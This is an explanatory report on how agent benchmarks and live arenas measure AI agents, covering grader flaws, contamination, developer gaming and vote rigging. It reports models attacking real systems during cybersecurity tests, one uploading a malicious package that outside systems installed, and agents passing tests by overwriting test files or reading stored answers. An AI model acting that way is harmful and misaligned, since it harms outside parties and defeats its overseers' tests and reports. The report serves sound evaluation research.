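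Someone also has to decide what each event in the trace means. A command that finds no matching files may look like a failure even when the empty result was what the agent needed to know. Arena found that its original rules made such mistakes and also missed errors inside longer commands. Since October, a language model has judged the purpose and result of each Bash command. This is probably more accurate, but the one signal that came directly from the computer now also depends on a model's judgment. For its separate Alignment Index, Arena uses judges from several companies and requires a majority to agree.

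Interpreting what users write is even harder. A program that counts words of praise would score "Great, now it deletes everything" as positive, although it is a complaint.

Some sessions have no clear ending to judge. *Tracing the Messy Middle* calls abandoned work the hardest outcome to identify, because at the time it looks the same as work whose result hasn't appeared yet. A user who closes the browser may have given up, taken a break, or copied the answer and left satisfied. The OpenAgents team had the same problem with its short conversations in 2023.

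An outsider could settle some of these doubts with a fixed benchmark by running the task again. Arena publishes its method and scores, but outsiders cannot rerun a session, and even Arena could replay only the agent's side. If a second agent gave a different first reply, the user's next recorded message would no longer fit.

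## Do test scores carry over to everyday use?

Someone choosing an agent for office work usually has little to go on except test scores. Benchmark builders hold that a hard, well-made test ranks agents in roughly the same order as real work would. Critics, including Wang and colleagues at Computer Agent Arena, hold that live conditions change the result. One of their examples is CoAct-1, which ranked lower with users than its benchmark score suggested. The two sides disagree about external validity, which is how well a test result predicts performance outside the test.

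A benchmark score might predict which of two agents will do better in everyday use, or how often an agent will succeed. Suppose agent A solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and agent B solves 60%, but at an accounting firm they solve 40% and 30% of tasks. The firm would choose the better agent by using the benchmark, but a manager who expected A to succeed 80% of the time would be badly disappointed. A buyer mostly needs the ranking to carry over, while anyone forecasting how much work agents will take over also needs the success rate to do so.

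### Live websites

By early 2025, the makers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, to check whether agents were that good.

The team started with 650 tasks from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. The new test has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related dataset and wrote 75 new ones. Each agent started on the right website with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

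| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

WebVoyager also uses live websites, so moving agents out of a sandbox can't explain the drop. Its tasks were easier and its grader was more lenient. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also passed many failed runs because the agent claimed success in its closing message.

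The ranking didn't carry over well either. Operator and Browser Use had scored about the same on WebVoyager, but Operator succeeded twice as often on the new tasks.

Still, a 90% success rate may be about right for users with short tasks. On tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. Across the six agents, average success was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps, and fell another 15.4 points on tasks of 11 steps or more. An agent's overall success rate on web tasks therefore means little without knowing how long the tasks are.

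Newer models didn't quickly close the gap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models in two harnesses on Online-Mind2Web, and the best combination, GPT-5 in SeeAct, scored 42.3%. In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent solved 69.2% of the usable WebVoyager tasks but 26.1% of the usable Online-Mind2Web tasks. *WebRetriever* (2026) covers many more websites, regions and industries, and human judges found that agents completed only 21.1% of its basic navigation tasks on average.

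Live testing also creates problems that ordinary users may not have. *Back to Basics* found that websites ran more bot checks as requests from one address increased, so it left two minutes between visits to the same site. Someone who visits a shop once might never see such a check. It also dropped 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were out of date or impossible from the test network, which raised the agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. Yet the automatic judge had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the dropped tasks.

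*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking. Many bags could meet that request, so the team set the scoring criteria in advance but did not specify a single correct answer. A language model scored the work, partly by checking the agent's claims against the web pages the agent cited. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 of the 77 requests (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of runs passed.

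The team also measured how quickly live results go out of date. When it judged the same set of answers again, their average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, because details on the cited pages had changed. But when the team ran three agents again a month later and judged each run promptly, it found no systematic decline, and the changes were small compared with the gaps between agents. This supports the benchmark builders on rankings, at least over one month and for three related agents.

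### Code that passes its tests

In early 2025, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for unfair tests. That spring, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. METR reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected to be faster.

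The trial measured people working with AI, while the benchmark measures agents working alone, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A tool could fix half of all issues by itself and still slow down an expert who has to check its work. But the trial shows that a success rate is weak evidence of how useful a tool is.

METR (2026) later examined one likely reason in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by five models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know who had written each patch.

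The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for their inconsistency. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

Even after the adjustment, pass rates from the automatic grader were on average 24 percentage points higher than approval rates. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, so the grader may distort the ranking of models as well as their success rates.

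This study is unusually clear evidence because it compares two graders on the same patches. However, the agents had only one attempt, while in real work a human developer normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026.

Real merge decisions are also an imperfect measure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 9,799 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed. They suspected that acceptance or rejection doesn't reliably show an agent's ability unless one also reads the review discussion.

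METR began a second developer trial in August 2025. Ten people from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR distrusts these estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off.

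The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helped most, and METR believes the true gain was probably larger. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also suggests this. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Fixed benchmarks don't have this problem, because nobody can withhold the tasks on which an agent does best. METR has since combined the two methods in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had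 real users and a fair comparison, but it covered only one task.

Other records from real projects suggest that agents now help with a lot of code. The research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The hours are estimates by three AI models, so the trend is more useful than the exact figures. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching rise in software releases.

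### Requests taken from real work

Many agent tests replace the user with a language model. MINT's check of this method covered only a single turn of helpful feedback, not users who change their minds or give up. A proper test would give the same tasks and agents to human and simulated users, and compare the agents' rankings as well as their success rates.

Some newer benchmarks take their requests from recorded sessions with real users. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SWE-Together, which starts with the first request in a coding session. The paper's own benchmark, also called ARE-bench, starts in the middle of a session.

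The 75 requests in ARE-bench, such as repairing a program or adding a table to a paper, come from agent sessions that recruited researchers shared along with their project folders. For each request, the agent gets the project files as they were at the time, including failed attempts and outdated drafts. It also gets a summary, condensed from 36 messages on average, of earlier requests that still apply. The agent delivers its work once, so the test needs no simulated user, but it can't measure how well an agent responds to correction.

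A run succeeds only if the work passes every item on a hidden checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of the items on average, and 47 of its 76 failed runs missed only one or two items.

Lin and colleagues then rescored the same work with shorter checklists:

| Model | Current request and general professional standards | Also earlier requests and existing files | Full checklist |
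|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

The change in the models' ranking is better evidence for the critics than the fall in success rates, since a longer checklist can only lower a success rate. With the shortest checklist the three models are nearly level and Kimi-K3 is slightly ahead, but with the full one it falls more than 11 points behind DeepSeek. A benchmark with a clean folder and complete instructions could easily miss this difference.

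In one task, the agent has to repair a program that trains a model. Two runs got the training going again. One passed all 20 grading items, but the other failed four because it had changed parts of the method described in a paper in the same folder. A grader that checked only whether training resumed would have passed both.

Even so, the 66.2% covers only requests of medium or high difficulty whose results the team could check, so it isn't GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate among researchers generally. Including easy requests would probably raise the rate, and nobody knows how including the uncheckable ones would change it.

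*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The tasks are meant to keep the vague instructions and scattered documents that such companies deal with. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, scored 64.41 out of 100, while the same model scored 53.45 in the Codex harness. Scores also varied by occupation, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. A human resources department that runs its agents in a different harness would therefore learn little from the overall score.

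Many companies can't easily check for themselves. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that they knew whether a model update improved their product. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

### Agents that suspect a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, and sometimes write this in their reasoning. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will be too favourable. But an agent might also take more risks in a test because it thinks nothing there is real.

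In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

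Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed, but later concluded that its reasoning was biased. When researchers restarted the run partway through with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A mistaken belief that they were in a test therefore explains only some of the models' behaviour.

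Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The results can't show what the models would do if they were convinced that the harm was real. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such situations arise in ordinary use and is unsure how precisely the simulations rank its models.

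Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company says that building evaluations that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is "an open research problem".

This difficulty probably matters less for tests of skill than for tests of conduct. A sales chart is right or wrong whatever the agent thinks about its surroundings, but whether the agent would use a colleague's password to finish the chart may depend on whether it thinks the colleague is real.

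### Who uses the arenas

Having real users doesn't make an arena's results representative. Random assignment makes Agent Arena's comparison fair among the people who visit the site, but those people may not be typical of everyone who uses agents at work. Chatbot Arena's founders expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and most of Computer Agent Arena's users were paid recruits.

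Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, which found that the tasks concentrated heavily on programming and poorly matched the occupations where most labour and economic value lie. In the week of data that Agent Arena published, only about 26% of tasks were coding and debugging. But Agent Arena sorted those sessions by kind of task, not by occupation, so the data can't show whether nurses, accountants or lawyers are missing.

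The mix of tasks can decide which agent comes first. An agent's overall success rate is

Overall rate = Σ (share of tasks of kind *k* × success rate on kind *k*)

Take two invented agents and two workplaces:

| Agent | Success on coding | Success on other work | Overall, with 26% coding | Overall, with 80% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| B | 70% | 58% | 61.1% | 67.6% |

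B is better for a workplace with Agent Arena's mix, and A is better for a team of programmers. Neither agent has changed.

Rankings also reverse between tasks in real results. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Sol led at looking things up and Claude Fable 5.1 led at planning, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first at producing customised documents and tools. On ARE-bench, Kimi-K3 came third of seven in coding but last in writing. Arena has separate indexes for coding, chat and other work, which help buyers choose the one closest to their own work. Reweighting Arena's results can't help people whose work never reaches the site, such as an accountant with confidential files.

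### Rankings from the same month

In November 2026, EverydayBench, ARE-bench and Agent Arena's coding index tested some of the same models. The table gives Arena's scores for each model's "Max" setting. Arena lists only the top 15 models for Task Completion, the signal based on whether users approve the work.

| Model | EverydayBench | ARE-bench | Arena coding index | Arena Task Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
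| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.55% | 56.9% | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.55% | not tested | 1,263 | 1,243 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not available | 66.2% | 1,241 | outside the top 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | not available | 39.6% | 1,127 | outside the top 15 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tie on EverydayBench, but Opus 5.5 leads by 117 points in Arena's coding scores. GPT-6.1 Sol beats Opus 5.5 on ARE-bench but trails it by 139 points in the arena. The three sources agree more on larger differences. ARE-bench and the coding index have three models in common, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is clearly last on both. More effort also tends to raise scores in both the tests and the arena. GPT-6 Sol rose from 29.87% to 45.45% on EverydayBench between its lowest and highest effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 85 points in the coding index between "High" and "Max".

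Chance could explain part of the disagreement. If a benchmark's 77 tasks are a random sample of everyday requests, a success rate near 55% has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a tie could easily hide a real difference. The 9-point gap on ARE-bench isn't decisive either, because it is based on only 75 tasks.

The tests also differ in their tasks, harnesses and scoring, so we can't tell whether live use caused the reversal. ARE-bench covers research work and ran GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, while Agent Arena uses its own harness for every model. ARE-bench requires every item on a checklist, while Agent Arena's scoring combines users' reactions with failed commands.

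### A study that could settle it

To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same agents on the same requests and score the work both ways. They could sample requests at random from consenting people in many occupations, keeping the vague and easy ones. They would assign each person an agent at random, as in Agent Arena. They would also save the starting files and later run every agent on a copy, as the ARE-bench team did. Experts would write the scoring criteria before anyone saw the results.

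This would give three success rates for each agent:

- *U*, the live work as judged by users
- *F*, the same live work as judged by the fixed criteria
- *C*, the work on the copies as judged by the fixed criteria

The difference between the live and the controlled result then splits into two parts:

*U* − *C* = (*U* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*)

The first bracketed part comes from the choice of judge, and the second from the working conditions. If *U* is 60%, *F* is 50% and *C* is 65%, the live and controlled results differ by only 5 points, because the 10 points added by users' more generous judgments partly offset the 15-point drop in live conditions. METR's study of maintainers measured something close to the first part for code. Comparing the agents' rankings on *U*, *F* and *C* would show whether their order carries over even where the success rates differ.

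Some work would be hard to copy, such as a job that involves sending emails and waiting for replies. For such work, researchers could simulate the user or correspondent and compare the simulated messages with the real ones, which would also test how realistic simulated users are.

The study would have to be much larger than today's benchmarks. Researchers would need roughly 1,570 live tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in success rate between two agents that each succeed about half the time. Finding enough users is feasible, since Agent Arena's coding index alone drew on more than a million sessions. Most of the cost would be for the experts' time. If they took half an hour per task to write criteria, 1,570 tasks would take 785 hours.

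## Errors, leaked answers and gaming in benchmarks and arenas

Even a correct benchmark score may not predict how well an agent would perform in an accountant's office. In several well-known tests, the scores were also wrong, because agents got credit for work they hadn't done or were denied credit for work they had completed.

Supporters of benchmarks and supporters of arenas each think the other side's scores are easier to distort. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) explained why the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put money into the company, and wrote that static benchmarks "are contaminated the moment they're published". A month earlier, *The Leaderboard Illusion* had argued that a few large developers had advantages on Chatbot Arena that raised their models' rankings. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there. Both sides had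 an interest in the answer, but also a good deal of evidence.

Scores go wrong for several reasons. Some errors are honest mistakes, such as a bug in a grader or a careless vote. Contamination occurs when test tasks or answers end up in a model's training data, often unintentionally. Gaming means that a developer or an agent pursues the score instead of the work it should measure.

### Broken tasks and broken graders

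Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre worked on both this paper and *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of arenas.

The audit rests on two links, each of which should hold in both directions:

has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes the test

A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task through a shortcut, or if a broken website stops a capable agent from completing it. It lacks outcome validity if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work. Of the ten benchmarks assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

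On the airline tasks in tau-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, an agent that sent empty replies scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rule and refuses, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

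This makes other scores on the airline tasks hard to interpret. Of every 100 tasks, 38 are impossible, so an agent that scores 60% may have passed all 38 and only 22 of the other 62, a success rate of about 35% on requests it could fulfil. The problem is much smaller in the retail part of tau-bench, where 6% of the tasks are impossible.

Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
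|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (airline) | an agent passes impossible tasks by doing nothing | 38 points for no work |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | the agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | the tests vary the numbers in the input but never its shape or layout in memory | about 31 points too high |
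| WebArena | the grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when live websites changed | 28 points too low for a leading open-source agent |

Some of OSWorld's Chrome tasks relied on websites that the builders couldn't freeze.

Small errors can matter a lot when the leading agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified let agents pass with an incorrect patch. They write that such errors made 24% of the top 50 places in the benchmark's ranking wrong.

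Builders can catch many of these faults before release with little effort. They can run an agent that does nothing and one that lists every possible answer, and neither should score well. They can also write a program that performs each task correctly and confirm that it passes, as the InterCode team did with its reference commands. Suspicious results can also reveal faults. While improving CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time. The agents could reach the target server directly through the test's internal network, without attacking anything. Closing that route lowered their success rate by 10%.

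A worse fault in CVE-Bench affected the grading of attacks that insert the command SLEEP into a database query and time the delay. The grader searched the log for the word SLEEP without checking that the command had run, so what looked like an execution-based check was in effect a text match. This inflated the scores by 32.5%.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair the original SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too.

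The record score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the reason for the slow progress. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task described. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time.

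The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Even if all the others are sound, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 84%, close to the record.

These faults make agents look worse than they are, but METR's study of maintainers and the analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite found a fault that makes them look better. The same test suite can reject a good patch because of a function's name and accept a bad one because no test covers the part it breaks.

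OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The tasks come from public code projects, which many model developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of the original fix or the task description for some tasks. Gemini gave details of one task's problem and fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

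Faulty tests and leaked answers made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had such a parameter. A model that had never seen the project would probably have failed, however good it was at programming.

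OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points memory added overall. If memory explains all 31 of those successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, as much as the record had risen in six months. But some of the successes may have been good guesses, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may not use it when working on the task.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probing found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix. It also favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though these cost much more. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of coding tests, since its models compete on them, but it published the evidence against its own model.

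### Agents that satisfy the grader

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests, for example, can change the tests instead of repairing the program. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could still overwrite them, because listing and overwriting files in such an archive does not require the password. In KernelBench, the correct answers remained in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

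An agent can game a benchmark without anything like a wish to cheat. Developers who train a model by rewarding passed tests reward shortcuts as much as solutions, and shortcuts are often easier to find. The model's score can then come mainly from a bug that an agent attempting the task as intended would never have found.

Benchmark builders respond by keeping the tests where the agent can't reach them, writing fresh tasks and reading the traces for signs of cheating. Scores on fresh tasks can't be compared with older scores, though such comparisons were one of the best arguments for fixed tests. Reading traces takes skilled people a long time, and hiding the tests makes the builder's mistakes harder to find. Zhu and colleagues recommend both publishing the tasks and protecting them from contamination, but a builder can only partly do both, for instance by publishing some tasks and withholding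 the rest.

### Errors in an arena

Chatbot Arena's scores contain chance errors and depend on which models are still taking part.

To measure chance error, the *Leaderboard Illusion* team entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. LMArena is right about the statistics, but anyone who looked only at the ranks would have seen two identical models several places apart.

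Retiring models causes a less obvious error. The team found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would never benefit from this change.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. If D retires before the second kind becomes common, the calculation includes its early losses but leaves out the wins it would have had later. This changes the final order of all four models, including those that never left. The simulation uses invented win rates, so it shows only that the error can happen. LMArena promised to mark retired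 models clearly.

### Arena data as training material

The closest thing an arena has to a leaked exam is a large collection of recent prompts. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. Developers can also use the prompts that don't repeat to learn what voters tend to ask.

Developers who run their models on their own servers receive every prompt the site sends to those models. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

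LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It also objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and said their share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose trained parameters anyone can download but whose training data or code remains closed. Together they have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

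To measure the effect of training on arena data, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of examples from the arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on the MMLU exam.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
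|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test judged by a model, so the result cannot show for certain how real votes would change. That is a fair objection to the 112% figure, but it would be surprising if training on voters' prompts helped on a test made from those prompts and not with the voters themselves.

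Arena has since published stronger evidence, at least for images. In October 2026, it announced a training method that combined 5 million of its votes with scores based on written criteria. The method raised the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place in the live ranking. The votes may have taught the model to make better images, to match the tastes of Arena's voters, or both, and its rank alone doesn't show which.

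### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 unreleased models under anonymous labels on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March, and no academic laboratory tested any. A developer could look at the private scores, release the best model and leave the rest unpublished.

This inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,400, and luck puts each measured score at 1,390 or 1,410 with equal chance. A single copy averages 1,400. Both copies come out at 1,390 only a quarter of the time, so the better of the two averages

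0.25 × 1,390 + 0.75 × 1,410 = 1,405

Real scores vary more smoothly, roughly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points. The expected gain from publishing the best of N identical versions is then *c*<sub>N</sub> × σ, where *c*<sub>N</sub> grows slowly with N. The table uses a σ of 10, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about ±20 points, similar to the intervals for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

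| Versions tested | *c*<sub>N</sub> | Expected gain if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much higher figures from its own simulation, but they are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had simply picked the spread that produced such numbers. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

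LMArena's figure is about right for identical models. With 3,000 votes for each version and evenly matched opponents, σ is about 6 points, which gives an expected gain of 14 points, or somewhat less if ties are counted. The gain also shrinks after release as new votes come in. If chance raised the winning version's score in its first 3,000 votes, only a tenth of that increase remains after 27,000 more.

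In practice, the versions a developer tests differ from one another. Suppose their true popularity with voters has a standard deviation of 20 points, and σ is still 10. The top scorer of 27 versions will then score about 45 points above the average version. Roughly 36 of those points reflect a real difference in popularity, and the other 9 are luck. If the same version were scored again using only new votes, its expected lead would be about 36 points.

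The main disagreement is over whether those 36 points are a fault. LMArena argues that a lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The critics argue that the model found this way may only be the one that best suits the people who vote on one website. For example, if voters like long answers, testing 27 versions helps a developer find the one that writes the longest answers.

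The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies enter more models because they make more. It adds that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. It rejects the charge that this policy was unstated, saying the rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules limited the public ranking to models that other people could also use (LMSYS, 2024). But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, so the old rules can't have been very clear about this.

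### Llama 4

The Llama 4 model in the arena's ranking, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had made available to download. The arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the arena.

According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental Llama 4 model gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one. Meta said it had never hidden the experiment and denied speculation that it had trained on test data. The ranking could mislead people even without fake votes or leaked answers. Voters may have judged the answers honestly, but their score belonged to a different model from the one readers of the ranking could use.

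Arena's rules are stricter now. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ, or if the model isn't public within two weeks of its score. If a model is already public, the developer can't stop a test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the result.

These rules deal with what happened with Llama 4. They don't stop a developer from choosing the best of many versions before release, because Arena adds only the released version to the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every private score and limiting the number of versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena offered a milder remedy in 2025. It would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more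 than ten models in parallel. That would reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck.

### How few votes can change first place

People can also try to rig an arena by voting for a favourite. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, one extra win against an equally strong opponent raises a model's score by about 347/*n* points, where *n* is its number of votes so far. A second-placed model with 10,000 votes that trails the leader by 5 points would need about 144 extra wins to catch up. Changing an existing loss to a win has twice the effect, so changing about 72 votes, less than 1% of the model's total, would be enough.

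To cast 144 fake votes for a model that appears in 5% of battles, a cheat would have to go through about 2,900 battles, because the site chooses which models appear. The cheat would also have to recognise the model before voting, although a developer might know its own model's style well enough to do this. The founders' test for odd voters would catch some cheats, but probably not careful ones.

Readers can best protect themselves by ignoring gaps as small as 5 points. With 10,000 votes, the 95% interval around a score is about ±7 points, so a 5-point lead is not reliable. Arena's rank spreads would show both models as possible winners. A cheat could still gain a headline about first place, which may be worth a lot to a company, but overturning a 50-point lead would take far more votes.

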